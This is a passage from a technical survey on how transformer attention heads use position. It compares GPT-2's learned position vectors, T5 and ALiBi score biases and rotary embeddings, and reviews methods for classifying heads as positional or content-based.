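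The method assumes that averaging across texts cancels out their content. If most texts began with a headline, typical headline words would end up in the positional part for the first few positions. Some evidence suggests this is not a large problem, since GPT-2 showed a similar structure on computer code, as did BLOOM, a model that uses ALiBi, on random tokens. Averaging also finds only position counted from the start of the text. A signal for "third sentence" appears at different positions in different texts, so most of it ends up in the residual. Song and Zhong acknowledge that the residual is not negligible and that they did not study it thoroughly. They also leave out the first token because its very large share of attention distorts the results.

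Gibson's positional kernels summarise the same kind of information as an attention pattern. Write the score as a positional part $g_{ij}$ plus a content part $c_{ij}$. The kernel is the softmax of the positional part alone, and the actual pattern reweights it by content:

$$\kappa_{ij}=\frac{e^{g_{ij}}}{\sum_{l\le i}e^{g_{il}}},\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\kappa_{ij}\,e^{c_{ij}}}{\sum_{l\le i}\kappa_{il}\,e^{c_{il}}}$$

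The kernel is the attention pattern the head would have if every token were the same. Suppose the kernel gives three tokens weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If the first token's content score is 1 higher than the others', its actual weight rises from 0.2 to 0.40.

In GPT-2's first layer, Gibson found three kinds of kernel: some cover only nearby tokens, some decline slowly with distance and some are almost uniform. The kernels change little with the attending word, so they can be described simply despite the mixed content–position term. Gibson combined six slowly declining heads into a single weighted summary of the preceding text and used it to predict which MLP neurons respond to which kinds of text, such as a neuron that distinguishes British from American spelling. Across 1,000 texts, the median correlation between the predicted and actual contributions to such neurons was 0.95. The prediction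 was less accurate for texts with unusual proportions of common words such as "the".

One can estimate kernels for later layers by averaging each head's keys at every position over about 500 texts. Unlike Song and Zhong's formula for the score, this method accounts for normalisation, because the model normalises vectors before computing keys. It assumes that the average content of a key is the same at every position. This assumption fails at the first few tokens, which heads often attend to when no other token is relevant, so researchers usually leave those tokens out. It also fails when a head tracks something like the number of the current sentence. Gibson's figure of 5% misplaced attention applies only to the first layer, and kernels for later layers are best treated as approximate.

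### What happens when the input shifts

Gibson's first-layer kernels keep roughly the same shape from one position to another, and Wennberg and Henter found a similar near-invariance in the position vectors. But Sinha and colleagues showed that GPT-2's predictions change when a sentence's position numbers are shifted.

The effect extends beyond judgements of grammar. Sinha and colleagues tested OPT models on six tasks, with zero or five examples in the prompt. Accuracy usually fell when they shifted the input, but for many individual prompts the best shift was not zero. They also fine-tuned several models, including GPT-2 and RoBERTa, on three language tasks with shifts of 0, 100, 200 or 300. The models did worse when the test shift differed from the training shift, and worse than the unshifted baseline even when the two shifts matched.

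Sinha and colleagues kept a special opening token at position 1 while shifting the sentence, which improved results for all the models. This complicates the interpretation because the distance to the opening token grew, even though the distances within the sentence stayed the same. A head that attended to the opening token by relative distance would also have been affected. However, the models did even worse when the opening token shifted with the rest, which left all distances unchanged. That comparison is the clearer evidence that they rely on absolute position.

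Small departures from invariance in individual heads may add up across layers, and the first position has a role that no other position can fill. An explanation of a GPT-2 head therefore needs checking at several absolute positions, even if the head's kernel looks the same at each.

### Reading a score bias directly

T5 and ALiBi avoid most of these difficulties because their bias $b(i-j)$ is the explicit positional part of the score in every layer. The model adds the bias after computing queries and keys, so there is no need to approximate the effect of normalisation. The positional kernel is the softmax of the bias.

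In ALiBi, one number per head, the slope $m$, fully describes the positional part of the score. When content scores are equal, a token's weight halves with every $\ln 2/m$ tokens of distance, which is about 1.4 tokens for a slope of 1/2 and 177 for a slope of 1/256. In T5, a plot of a head's 32 learned numbers shows its whole positional bias. The layers share these numbers, so a model with twelve heads per layer has just 384 in total. Only the differences between a head's numbers matter, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the softmax output.

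Gibson considers T5 and ALiBi "far easier to manage" than added position vectors, and RoPE harder to manage than them. In a rotary model, a head could favour one word over another at even positions and reverse that preference at odd ones. Gibson's preliminary look at Pythia, a family of rotary models, could not rule out behaviour like this. The biases of T5 and ALiBi cannot produce it, so these two schemes are the strongest counterexample to the claim that rotating is easier to explain than adding.

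They are readable because of where the model adds position, and the positions need not be relative. In *A Simple and Effective Positional Encoding for Transformers*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2021) trained models that add a separate learned term to the score for each pair of absolute positions, so they could plot these terms directly. The terms depended mainly on distance, but the first token had a special pattern that a bias based only on distance cannot express. Such a scheme passes the separation test but may not pass the shift test.

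Separating the word and position parts of the score doesn't have to reduce accuracy either. In *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, Ke, He and Liu (2020) removed the mixed terms by computing word and position matches with separate matrices, and their model improved on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. *DeBERTa* instead keeps both mixed terms, on the grounds that the match between two words can depend on their distance. Chen and colleagues compared schemes in models of the same design. The average GLUE score was 85.2 for T5's bias, for Ke, He and Liu's scheme, and for Peter Shaw's older scheme, which has a mixed term. It was 84.8 for position vectors added at the input.

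Reading the bias still leaves much of a head unexplained. The developers chose ALiBi's slopes, so the slopes show nothing about what the model learned. The score also depends on content. With a slope of 1/256, moving a token 100 places further back lowers its score by only 0.39, which a modest difference in content can outweigh. A head with a nearly flat bias may attend to one precise place because of the words there, and a head with a steep bias may still respond to a strong match further back.

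The supposed content part of a score can also depend on position. In an ALiBi model, the queries and keys contain no information about position in the first layer, but they may from the second layer on, because the causal mask gives each token a different number of earlier tokens to average over. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) presents a proof that in a randomly initialised model with no position encoding, the variance of the attention output decreases with position. The lower layers of a trained model showed a similar decrease.

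Song and Zhong's averages support the same conclusion for trained models with other encodings. On ordinary web text, the positional part of the residual vectors had a relative size of 0.84 in GPT-2, 0.30 in BLOOM and 0.14 in Llama 2, which uses RoPE. BLOOM uses ALiBi and adds no position vectors to the residual stream, so this signal must arise inside the model. Its heads can use the signal through the ordinary query-key dot product, which a plot of the ALiBi slopes does not show.

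## Reading the positional part of a score when queries and keys are rotated

A T5 or ALiBi head has a separate positional number that an analyst can plot, but a rotary head does not. As a function of the distance between the two tokens, its score is a sum of waves, one for each plane of rotation. The content of the tokens sets both the height of each wave and the distance at which it peaks. To explain how a rotary head uses position, an analyst has to find out which planes contribute most and whether their waves stay the same across token pairs.

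### One wave for each plane

In a single plane, the query and the key are arrows. Let $\varphi$ be the angle from the query to the key before rotation. RoPE turns the query by $i\theta$ and the key by $j\theta$, so at offset $n=i-j$ the angle between them is $\varphi-n\theta$. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. With $m$ numbering the planes, and without the constant $\sqrt d$, the score is

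$$s_{ij}=\sum_m \lVert q_i^{(m)}\rVert\,\lVert k_j^{(m)}\rVert\,\cos\!\left(\varphi_{ij}^{(m)}-n\theta_m\right)$$

The lengths set the height of each wave. Each wave peaks at an offset of $\varphi/\theta$ tokens and again after every full turn of $2\pi/\theta$ tokens.

In "only Ann left", the query at "left" points at 45 degrees, the key of "only" at 90 degrees and the key of "Ann" at 0 degrees. The angle $\varphi$ from query to key is 0.79 radians for "only" and −0.79 for "Ann". At one radian per token, the wave for "only" has a height of 1.41 and peaks 0.79 tokens back. The wave for "Ann" is twice as high. It peaks 0.79 tokens ahead, where the causal mask blocks attention, and again about 5.5 tokens back. The two words differ in how strongly they match "left" and in the distance at which they match it best, so no single positional curve fits both.

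Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding* and argue that this mixing harms models. In their alternative, PoPE, content sets only the lengths of the arrows, and the angle $\varphi$ is a learned constant for each plane. No word can therefore change the distance at which a wave peaks. Content still multiplies the positional wave, however, so the score does not split into a sum of content and position terms as ALiBi's does.

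On a task in which the model has to find a given letter in a string and name the letter a set number of places to its left or right, a transformer with RoPE reached 11% accuracy and one with PoPE reached 95%. The gap was much smaller on web text, where models with 774 million parameters had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 15.85 with RoPE and 15.45 with PoPE. PoPE also differs from RoPE in other ways, such as having twice as many frequencies. A variant that kept the lengths non-negative with a different function did no better than RoPE on web text, so the improvement there cannot all come from removing the content-dependent angle.

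### Rotary scores need not fall with distance

Su and colleagues argued for RoPE partly because attention scores decay as tokens get further apart. The formula gives this decay when the query and key point the same way in every plane, because the waves all peak at offset 0 and then drift out of step, so their sum falls. Barbero and colleagues reproduced the decay with queries and keys whose coordinates were all equal to one, but it disappeared when they drew the coordinates at random from a normal distribution. They also proved that the expected score of such random vectors is zero at every distance, because a random vector with no preferred direction still has none after it is rotated.

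A head can also place the peak at any chosen offset $r$. If the key is a copy of the query turned by $r\theta_m$ in each plane, every wave peaks at offset $r$, and the score is larger there than at any other offset. Barbero and colleagues use this construction to prove that any chosen distance can receive the largest weight. An analyst therefore cannot assume that a rotary head prefers nearby tokens, whereas the bias of an ALiBi head does justify that assumption.

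### Building a previous-token head

Suppose a head uses one plane that turns by one radian per token. Before rotation, the key is one radian ahead of the query in this plane for every pair of tokens, and the product of their lengths is 10. The score for a key $n$ tokens back is then $10\cos(1-n)$, which peaks at the previous token. The second row of scores below adds a plane that turns by half a radian per token and contributes at most 10, also at the previous token.

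| Offset | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 14 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plane | 5.4 | 10 | 5.4 | −4.2 | 9.6 | 9.1 | 9.998 |
| Two planes | 14.2 | 20 | 14.2 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 18.8 | 0.0 |

With one plane, the previous token gets about 98% of the weight among offsets 0 to 3. But the score repeats every 6.28 tokens, so if the text extends to offset 7, the previous token's share falls to 59% and the token seven back gets 40%. Offset 45 is almost exactly seven periods past the previous token, so their scores are practically the same.

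The second plane removes both of these rivals but leaves a weaker one at offset 14. Adding more frequencies pushes the rivals further out. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (2026) notes that longer texts contain more competing offsets, which makes near-coincidences more likely and the head's behaviour brittle. It also tested trained models on two simple string tasks. RoPE usually helped models recognise strings that end in a particular letter, but with the standard base of 10,000 they stayed perfect only up to an average length of 45.5 letters. On strings that begin with a particular letter, models without position encoding stayed perfect up to 470.5 letters on average, longer than rotary models with any of the seven bases in the study.

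The example also assumes that, before rotation, the query and key have the same lengths and the same angle between them for every pair of tokens. Wendler (2025), in *Notes on rotary positional embeddings (RoPE)*, shows how a head can meet this assumption. If the residual stream has one direction whose value is the same at every token, the query and key matrices can use only that direction. Wendler built such a head by hand with 64 coordinates and tried it on 20 tokens. Multiplying the queries by a larger constant made the attention pattern sharper, and with a factor of 100 it looked like the patterns of previous-token heads in real models.

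Trained models contain similar constructions. Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, averaged the queries and keys of each head in Phi-1, a small language model, and measured the angle between the two averages in every plane. In the fastest plane, which turns by one radian per token, the heads with the longest arrows had angles of about one radian. Their waves therefore peak at the previous token, as in the example. Phi-1 adds a fixed bias vector to its queries and keys, which gives them a constant component.

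Barbero and colleagues found two positional heads in the first layer of Gemma 7B. Head 5 attends to the current token and head 8 to the previous one. The researchers compared the scores with the highest score that the lengths of the query and key allow, which a head reaches only if the rotated vectors point the same way. For most tokens in their sample, head 5's score for the current token was 70 to 81% of this maximum. At one token it was 383 out of a possible 484, while the score for the previous token was 82.

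Head 8 follows the construction more loosely. Its scores for the previous token were between 18 and 45% of the maximum, which Barbero and colleagues attribute to a rotation being harder to learn than equal queries and keys. The head still works because the previous token's score was at least 10 points above the current token's. The formula therefore explains the head's preference for the previous token well, but it doesn't describe all of the head's weights.

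Barbero and colleagues prove that a head without rotation (NoPE) cannot do this on its own. Their counterexample is a text with an opening token followed by the same word twice. In the first layer, both copies have the same key, so they get the same score and neither can receive more than half the weight. Later layers can avoid this limit because the causal mask allows earlier heads to add information about order to the residual stream. But heads 5 and 8 of Gemma 7B are in the first layer, so no earlier heads can supply that information.

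### What the slow planes do

Barbero and colleagues found that most of the length of Gemma 7B's queries and keys is in the slow planes at every layer, with noticeable use of the fast planes mainly in the first and last layers. Value vectors, which RoPE does not rotate, showed no such pattern. The distribution for queries and keys was almost the same for Italian, Chinese, Python code and arithmetic, so it appears to be a property of the weights rather than the text.

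Barbero and colleagues suggest that heads use the slow planes to match content. These planes hardly rotate over ordinary distances, so a match there adds about as much to the score from 50 tokens back as from 5. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) also reports that heads can do well on content tasks when they have access to low frequencies.

Wendler demonstrated the effect with 999 tokens that all matched the last token equally well. A head that used every coordinate spread its attention unevenly over them, while one that used only the slowest-rotating coordinates spread it almost evenly. However, restricting a head to those coordinates leaves it fewer for matching content.

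One head in Gemma 7B combines both uses. In a word such as "I'm", the token after the apostrophe attends to the apostrophe, and all other tokens attend to the special token at the start of the text. An apostrophe one token back scores about 7, the opening token about 2, and everything else between about −12 and 0. Barbero and colleagues conclude that the fast planes detect an apostrophe in the previous position, while a slow plane provides the default attention to the opening token.

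They give the vectors for that slow plane, so we can check how it works. The plane turns by about 0.0002 radians per token. Its query-key product is −85.5 for ordinary tokens and +24.9 for the opening token. Dividing by $\sqrt d$, which is 16 in this model, gives contributions of −5.3 and +1.6 to the score. Over Gemma's context of about 8,000 tokens, the plane makes only a quarter turn, and the products at the far end are still about −106 and +21. The plane reliably detects the opening token only because the text is short enough. With the same vectors in a longer text, the opening token's contribution would turn negative at about 11,000 tokens, and ordinary tokens more than about 12,000 back would start to contribute positively.

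Jonasson shows that slow planes can also affect which positions a head attends to. In one Phi-1 head that attends to the nearest few tokens, a slow plane contributes −35 to the unscaled score at offset 0, and its contribution becomes more negative with distance. Removing it raises the scores of all tokens up to about 50 back by nearly the same amount, so their attention weights relative to one another barely change after softmax. Further back, the effect is large. The faster waves nearly peak together again at certain distances, much as they do at offset 45 in the worked example, and without the slow plane the head would attend to the tokens there.

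A plane can do this only under two conditions. For its contribution to stay below its starting value throughout a context of $L$ tokens, it must not complete a full turn, so $\theta<2\pi/L$. The wave must also start on its way down and not climb back to its starting height before the end of the context, which requires

$$\varphi>\pi+\frac{L\theta}{2}$$

Jonasson calls planes that behave this way rotary offset features. In the slow plane of Gemma's apostrophe head, the angle for ordinary tokens is 4.06 radians, slightly above the minimum of 3.96 that the formula gives for 8,000 tokens. The same plane therefore distinguishes the opening token by its content and lowers the scores of distant ordinary tokens.

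The frequency limit also predicts where unusually long key arrows appear. In Phi-1, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, only 28 to 31% of the planes are slow enough to meet the limit, but they contain 92 to 100% of these outliers, depending on the model and the length cutoff for outliers. The angle condition is less exact. It holds for 66 to 100% of the outliers, and many of the others miss it by less than a tenth of a radian.

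These outlier planes help to explain attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of attention regardless of what the model is processing. In the Phi-1 head, the average key in the slow plane points away from the average query. Of more than 800 tokens in the sample text, only the end-of-text marker and the first line break had keys that pointed towards the average query. The head attended heavily to both from all later positions. Averages alone would not show this because the sinks' keys differ from the mean, so an analyst also needs to look at individual keys.

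Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, dispute the idea that slow planes are semantic. They point out that a slow wave still changes with distance, only more gradually. A plane can rank distances unambiguously up to half a turn, or $\pi/\theta$ tokens, and within that range a faster plane separates them better. If the relevant information lies at most $W$ tokens back, the best frequency by their measure is therefore $\pi/W$.

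They tested this on artificial sequences of 4,096 tokens, divided into blocks whose tokens shared a hidden value. A two-layer model always had to predict the token 16 places back, and only the block length changed, from 32 to 2,048. As the blocks grew longer, the model used slower planes. Its average frequency was about 3.02 divided by the block length, close to the predicted $\pi$. The meaning of the tokens did not cause this shift, so a preference for slow planes is not in itself evidence of semantic matching. Natural language has dependencies at many distances, though, and the theory does not predict a single best frequency for it.

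*Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) locates a band of planes that models use to represent position across the whole text. In models trained on 2,048 tokens, these planes completed a turn in about 2,650 to 3,500 tokens with a base of 10,000, and in about 2,650 to 4,100 with a base of 1,000,000. Changing the base changed which planes formed the band, but their periods stayed similar, at about 1.3 to 2 times the training length. These planes satisfy Jonasson's frequency limit. When the researchers withheld the band during training, models became markedly better at retrieving a single fact from texts longer than those in training.

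The label "semantic" fits planes that barely rotate within the training length better than it fits this band. Even for those planes, a researcher has to examine the keys, because a long vector may reflect a content match, default attention to the first token or a penalty on distant tokens.

### Removing the slowest rotations

Barbero and colleagues prove that content matching breaks down in long texts for a head with a single rotating plane. Multiples of the rotation angle eventually come close to every possible angle, so moving the target or another token to a suitable distance can make the wrong token score highest. The distance at which the match fails depends on the frequency. Over Llama 3's 128,000-token context, the slowest plane would make about two full turns with a base of 10,000, but it makes only a small fraction of a turn with the model's actual base of 500,000. On this account,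 a larger base helps with long texts because it protects content matches from rotation, not because it slows a decay in attention.

If content matching is the main use of the slowest planes, a model should not need them to rotate at all. In p-RoPE, a fraction $p$ of the planes keep their rotations and the slowest ones stop turning. Barbero and colleagues trained models with the design of Gemma 2B from scratch on texts of 8,192 tokens and measured perplexity on held-out data, where lower is better:

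| Scheme | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 4.8594 | 6.6429 |
| RoPE, base 10,000 | 4.4627 | 6.4429 |
| RoPE, base 500,000 | 4.4485 | 6.4593 |
| p-RoPE, slowest quarter fixed | 4.4414 | 6.4422 |
| Fastest quarter fixed instead | 4.4592 | 6.4683 |
| p-RoPE, slowest three quarters fixed | 4.5302 | 6.5111 |

Fixing the slowest quarter gave the best result on both datasets, but the improvement over ordinary RoPE was about half a percent on Wikipedia and almost nothing on FlanV2, a collection of instructions and answers. On Wikipedia, fixing the fastest quarter also did slightly better than ordinary RoPE. These results show that models can work without the slowest rotations. They are weaker evidence that those rotations were damaging content matches, because 8,192 tokens is too short for most of the predicted damage to appear. Barbero and colleagues say they lacked the resources to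 test longer contexts.

Later work also suggests that models need few rotations. *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (2026) found that rotating as little as 10% of the coordinates can match the final loss of full RoPE, depending on the architecture and text length. Models with no rotation trained more slowly and sometimes had sudden jumps in loss. *LeRoPE* (2026) describes research in which the planes slower than those in the band of long arrows could have their rotation removed after training with little harm to performance.

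Google has since adopted p-RoPE in released models. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), global layers, which attend to the whole text, rotate only a quarter of the planes, while local layers, which attend to nearby tokens, use ordinary RoPE. In the earlier experiment, rotating a quarter of the planes in every layer did worse than full RoPE, but Gemma 4 has four or five local layers with full rotation for each global layer.

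p-RoPE leaves some planes unrotated, which removes their waves from the formula. Each of these planes contributes an ordinary dot product that is the same at every distance, so an analyst can read that part of each head's score as purely content-based.

### Fixed planes, but a different matrix for every offset

The rotation gives the planes a fixed meaning, which helps anyone trying to explain a head from its weights. But it also makes the task harder by removing the single matrix that describes which words match in ordinary attention.

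A symmetry result from Tran and colleagues shows why the planes have a fixed meaning. In ordinary attention, one can apply any invertible matrix $U$ to the keys and undo it on the queries without changing the scores, while RoPE allows only turning and rescaling within each plane. The rotation stands between the query and key matrices, so the change cancels only if applying $U$ before or after every rotation gives the same result. Since the planes turn at different speeds, $U$ cannot mix them. For a head with 64 coordinates, this reduces the numbers an analyst could choose freely from 4,096 to 64, two for each plane.

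The theorem requires distinct heads and full-rank query, key, value and output matrices. Almost all possible weights meet these conditions. The theorem covers a single attention layer without a causal mask, but the changes it permits also preserve the output of a masked layer, because they don't alter any score. RoPE does not rotate values, so it does not restrict how they can be changed.

The remaining freedom limits what researchers can read from a plane. Doubling every query arrow in one plane and halving every key arrow there has no effect on the model's output, so the length of a query arrow means nothing by itself, and neither does its direction. Only the product of the two lengths and the angle between the arrows are fixed, and the wave formula uses both. Barbero and colleagues plot query and key lengths separately, so their results are open to this ambiguity in principle, although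 both sets of lengths show the same concentration in slow planes. Wu and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by measuring the average squared height of each wave. By that measure, Qwen2.5-1.5B used all frequencies almost equally before training and mostly the slow ones afterwards.

The choice of $U$ does not affect the matrix $M=W_Q^{\top}W_K$, so researchers who study ordinary attention can use $M$ to see which words score highest for a given query, even though the coordinates have no fixed meaning. Under RoPE, $M$ gives the right scores only at offset 0. In the running example, $M$ gives "Ann" a score of 2 and "only" a score of 1 for the query "left". At one token back, the actual scores are −0.60 for "Ann" and 1.38 for "only", so the ranking reverses. Researchers therefore have to specify a distance before they can say which word a head scores higher.

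The matrices for different offsets are closely related, however. Each is a combination of the same fixed parts:

$$W_Q^{\top}R_{-n}W_K=\sum_m\bigl[\cos(n\theta_m)\,A_m+\sin(n\theta_m)\,B_m\bigr]$$

$A_m$ and $B_m$ are built from plane $m$'s rows of the query and key matrices, and the sum of all the $A_m$ is $M$. A head with 64 planes has 128 of these matrices, however long the text is, but an analyst may need far fewer. If a plane turns by 0.0002 radians per token, its contribution changes by at most a tenth of its amplitude over 500 tokens, so one table of word preferences approximates it fairly well over that range. In models that rotate only some coordinates, such as GLM-5, the unrotated part has one exact table for all distances.

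The cosine terms are the same for a token $n$ places back and one $n$ places ahead, so only the sine terms distinguish between the two directions. In *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, Hengyu Li (2026) tested whether trained heads depend on the sine terms by removing them from one head at a time in three rotary models. Li measured the loss on repeated sequences, which induction heads normally predict well. In each model, the largest increase came from removing the sine terms from one of the two strongest previous-token heads. The loss rose from 0.52 to 2.24 in Pythia-410M, from 0.56 to 1.11 in Pythia-1.4B and from 0.30 to 0.91 in Llama 3 8B. For at least 92% of heads, the removal had almost no effect.

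The same study found signs of rotation in $M$ itself. Hengyu Li measured how much each head's matrix rotates vectors rather than stretches them, and ranked the heads within each model by this measure. The five strongest previous-token heads had median ranks between the 79th and 89th percentiles in the three rotary models, but between the 14th and 26th in three models with learned position vectors and one with ALiBi. Seven models, only one of them with ALiBi, are a small sample for a general rule, but the contrast fits the algebra, because a rotary head has to encode its preference for the previous token as a rotation in the query and key weights.

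But training can find other solutions. Hengyu Li also trained two-layer rotary models with a penalty that forced the sine terms to zero. These models took about 1.4 times as long to learn to continue repeated patterns, but their previous-token heads still peaked one token back. A head can do this with a preference that is equally strong one token back and one token ahead, because the causal mask hides the token ahead. The formula therefore gives the parts a rotary head can use to build a positional pattern, but an analyst has to inspect the trained weights to find out which ones a particular head uses.

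## Telling positional heads from content heads

Barbero and colleagues found the two positional heads in Gemma 7B's first layer by examining plots of individual heads. That is too slow for a whole model, since even the small Phi-3-mini has 1,024 heads. Several researchers have designed measures that automatically sort heads into positional heads, which attend to particular positions in the text, and content heads, which attend to particular tokens. Some measures reorder the text, some use average attention patterns, and one needs only the weights. Different measures can label the same head differently.

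### Swapping tokens

A direct test is to move tokens around and see whether the attention moves with them. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention in Transformers*, turn this idea into two definitions. Write $s(x,j)$ for the score that a fixed query gives to a token vector $x$ at position $j$. On a given text, a head acts positionally if the score at each position stays the same whichever of the earlier tokens stands there. It acts symbolically, their word for following content, if each token keeps its score wherever it stands. For all earlier positions $j$ and $k$:

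$$\text{positional: } s(x_k,j)=s(x_j,j)\qquad\qquad \text{symbolic: } s(x_j,k)=s(x_j,j)$$

Each definition describes a head on one text with one query, so the same head can act positionally on one text and symbolically on another. A NoPE head acts symbolically on every text because its score formula doesn't include position. A rotary head acts positionally on any text whose earlier tokens all have the same key. On such a text, a NoPE head satisfies both definitions, and all its scores are equal.

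Equal scores are in fact the only way to satisfy both definitions. Urrutia and colleagues prove this with an inequality in which the means run over all pairs of earlier positions:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s)\;\le\;\underbrace{\mathrm{mean}\,\bigl[s(x_k,j)-s(x_j,j)\bigr]^2}_{\text{change the token, keep the place}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{mean}\,\bigl[s(x_j,k)-s(x_j,j)\bigr]^2}_{\text{keep the token, change the place}}$$

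The left side is the variance of the scores in the actual text. The proof, in the longer preprint *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, compares the scores of any two tokens in two steps. It first puts the second token in the first one's place, then moves it back to its own. The first step changes the score little if the head is nearly positional, and the second changes it little if the head is nearly symbolic. If both changes are small, all tokens have almost the same score, so the head attends to them almost evenly.

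The ALiBi scores for "only Ann left" illustrate the inequality. "Only" scores 0 at two tokens back and would score 0.5 at one token back, while "Ann" scores 1.5 at one token back and would score 1 at two. The actual scores, 0 and 1.5, have a variance of 0.5625. Changing the token contributes 0.5 to the right side of the inequality and moving it contributes 0.125, for a total of 0.625. On this text, the head is neither symbolic nor positional, though it is closer to symbolic.

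These definitions suit rotary models better than GPT-2 because they assume that position enters the score separately from the token's vector. In GPT-2 the vector includes the position, so a moved vector would carry its old position with it. Under a literal reading of the definitions, every GPT-2 head would count as symbolic. A fair test of GPT-2 has to reorder the words and leave the position vectors where they are.

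### Turning the definitions into scores

Few heads satisfy either definition exactly, so Urrutia and colleagues use graded scores. They divide a text into blocks, swap two of the blocks, and compare the average attention weight at the two places before and after. If the weights were $(d_i,d_j)$ before the swap and $(d_i',d_j')$ after it, then

$$\text{positional score}=\cos\bigl[(d_i',d_j'),(d_i,d_j)\bigr],\qquad \text{symbolic score}=\cos\bigl[(d_i',d_j'),(d_j,d_i)\bigr]$$

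Here cos is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two pairs of numbers are in the same proportion. The final scores are averages over many swaps, and swaps between blocks with very different weights count more.

Suppose a text contains the lines "Alice likes the color Red" and "Bob likes the color Blue". The tokens in Alice's line have an average weight of 0.08 and those in Bob's line 0.02. The two lines then trade places, and the head might respond in any of these ways:

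| Weight at Alice's old place | Weight at Bob's old place | Positional score | Symbolic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

In the first row, the attention stays with the place. In the second it follows the word "Alice", and in the third it mostly does. In the last row, word and place matter equally, so the swap leaves the attention evenly split between the two places.

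High values on both scores can therefore come from a head that responds to both position and content, or from one that barely distinguishes the two lines. If the original weights were 0.050 and 0.048, both scores would exceed 0.999 whether the weights stayed in place or moved with the lines. But a head that gives one line twice the weight of the other, and equal weights after the swap, scores 0.95 on both, even though it has a clear preference and half of that preference comes from position. The scores alone can't separate these cases, so an analyst also has to look at the attention pattern.

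### Results for Gemma, Llama and Qwen

Urrutia and colleagues applied the scores to five rotary models: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, and Qwen2 0.5B and 1.5B. Each prompt listed 256 people and their favourite colours, then asked about one person. The researchers swapped lines among nine evenly spaced positions and measured attention from the last token.

In Gemma 2, heads in early layers tended to score high on position and heads in late layers high on content. Across the model, a high score on one usually came with a low score on the other, as the theorem would suggest. However, the balance depended on the question. Most heads behaved symbolically when the question was about the first person on the list, and the positional scores gradually rose as the person asked about moved towards the end. The weights were the same throughout, so describing a head as a "content head" is incomplete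 without specifying the prompts.

The task also limits what the scores can detect. All the swaps are inside the list, while the attending token is in the answer after it. A previous-token head puts nearly all its weight on the token just before the attending one, which is outside the list. Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the weights, so the test would label such a head based on the small amount of attention it gives to the list.

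Urrutia and colleagues also ran a finer version of the test, treating each rotary plane as a small head and calculating its two scores. Slow planes behaved symbolically and moderately fast ones positionally, consistent with what Barbero and colleagues had seen in particular heads of Gemma 7B. The fastest planes often scored high on both, with nearly uniform attention. Averaging over lines may contribute to this last result, because the fastest plane's six-token period is roughly the length of one line. Each line therefore contains about one full wave, which makes the averages nearly equal.

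Head 12.0 of Gemma 2 combines several kinds of behaviour. Its attention follows the swapped lines in one plane, stays in place in another and is close to uniform in a third. The whole head scores high on both the symbolic and positional measures. Most of the length of its key vectors is in the slow planes, which explains the symbolic score, and some is spread over intermediate planes, which explains the positional one. Explaining the head therefore requires knowing both how each plane behaves and how much it contributes to the score.

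### Tasks that need one kind of head

In released models, frequency and behaviour are correlated, but this does not show that one causes the other. To test whether it does, Urrutia and colleagues trained very small models on tasks that require a particular behaviour.

In the index task, the model reads a list of symbols followed by a number and has to return the symbol at that position. A purely symbolic head cannot solve this task because its output is the same for every ordering of the list, while the correct answer changes with the order. A head with a single rotating plane can solve it by giving every symbol the same key and using the number to set the query's starting angle, so that position $i$ scores $\cos(\theta(j-i))$ when the model needs position $j$. With $\theta=\pi/n$, the score in a list of length $n$ peaks only at position $j$. The starting angle also has to account for the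 query's own position at the end of the list, so this solution works for only one length.

In the retrieval task, the model gets a list of symbol-number pairs and has to return the pair that starts with a given symbol. A positional head fails because swapping the correct pair with another moves the answer out of the position the head favours. A head without rotation succeeds by matching symbols. The impossibility proof holds only if the head alone computes the answer. An MLP that processes the head's output can sometimes recover the right pair, and the preprint gives an example with three tokens.

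The partial induction task requires both abilities. The symbol appears at least twice, and the model has to return the pair from its last appearance. A head with two planes can do this if one plane does not rotate and matches the symbol, while the other rotates slowly and adds a bonus for recent tokens. The bonus has to be small, or a recent wrong symbol would outscore an older correct one.

The trained models had one layer, one head and, for the first two tasks, one plane. They read 32 tokens and a query, and the researchers varied the plane's speed from no rotation to one full turn over the text. Models with slow planes did badly on the index task, and models with faster planes did badly on retrieval. One-plane models failed at partial induction, but models with one fixed and one rotating plane succeeded unless the rotating plane turned too fast.

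In these small models, frequency determines which task a head can learn. The "fast" planes in the experiment make one turn in 33 tokens, and about two dozen of the 128 planes in a Gemma 2 head turn faster than that. The experiment therefore supports the link between moderately fast planes and positional behaviour but does not cover the fastest planes. Larger models can also combine many planes and heads, so one unsuitable frequency need not stop them from learning a task.

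The wrong frequency also produces a pattern of errors. When the plane was too slow for the index task, accuracy was lowest for answers in the middle of the list. A slow wave has a broad peak, so nearby positions score almost as high as the correct one, and a position in the middle has such neighbours on both sides instead of just one. When the plane was too fast for the retrieval task, accuracy was highest in the middle and lowest at the edges. Urrutia and colleagues prove that both patterns occur in simplified heads. They note that the first resembles "lost in the middle", the tendency of language models to overlook information halfway through a long prompt, but do not show that the two have the same cause. A follow-up paper, *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia and Sanchez Macias, 2026), uses the same scores to track heads while a model learns multi-step reasoning tasks.

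### Testing the average pattern

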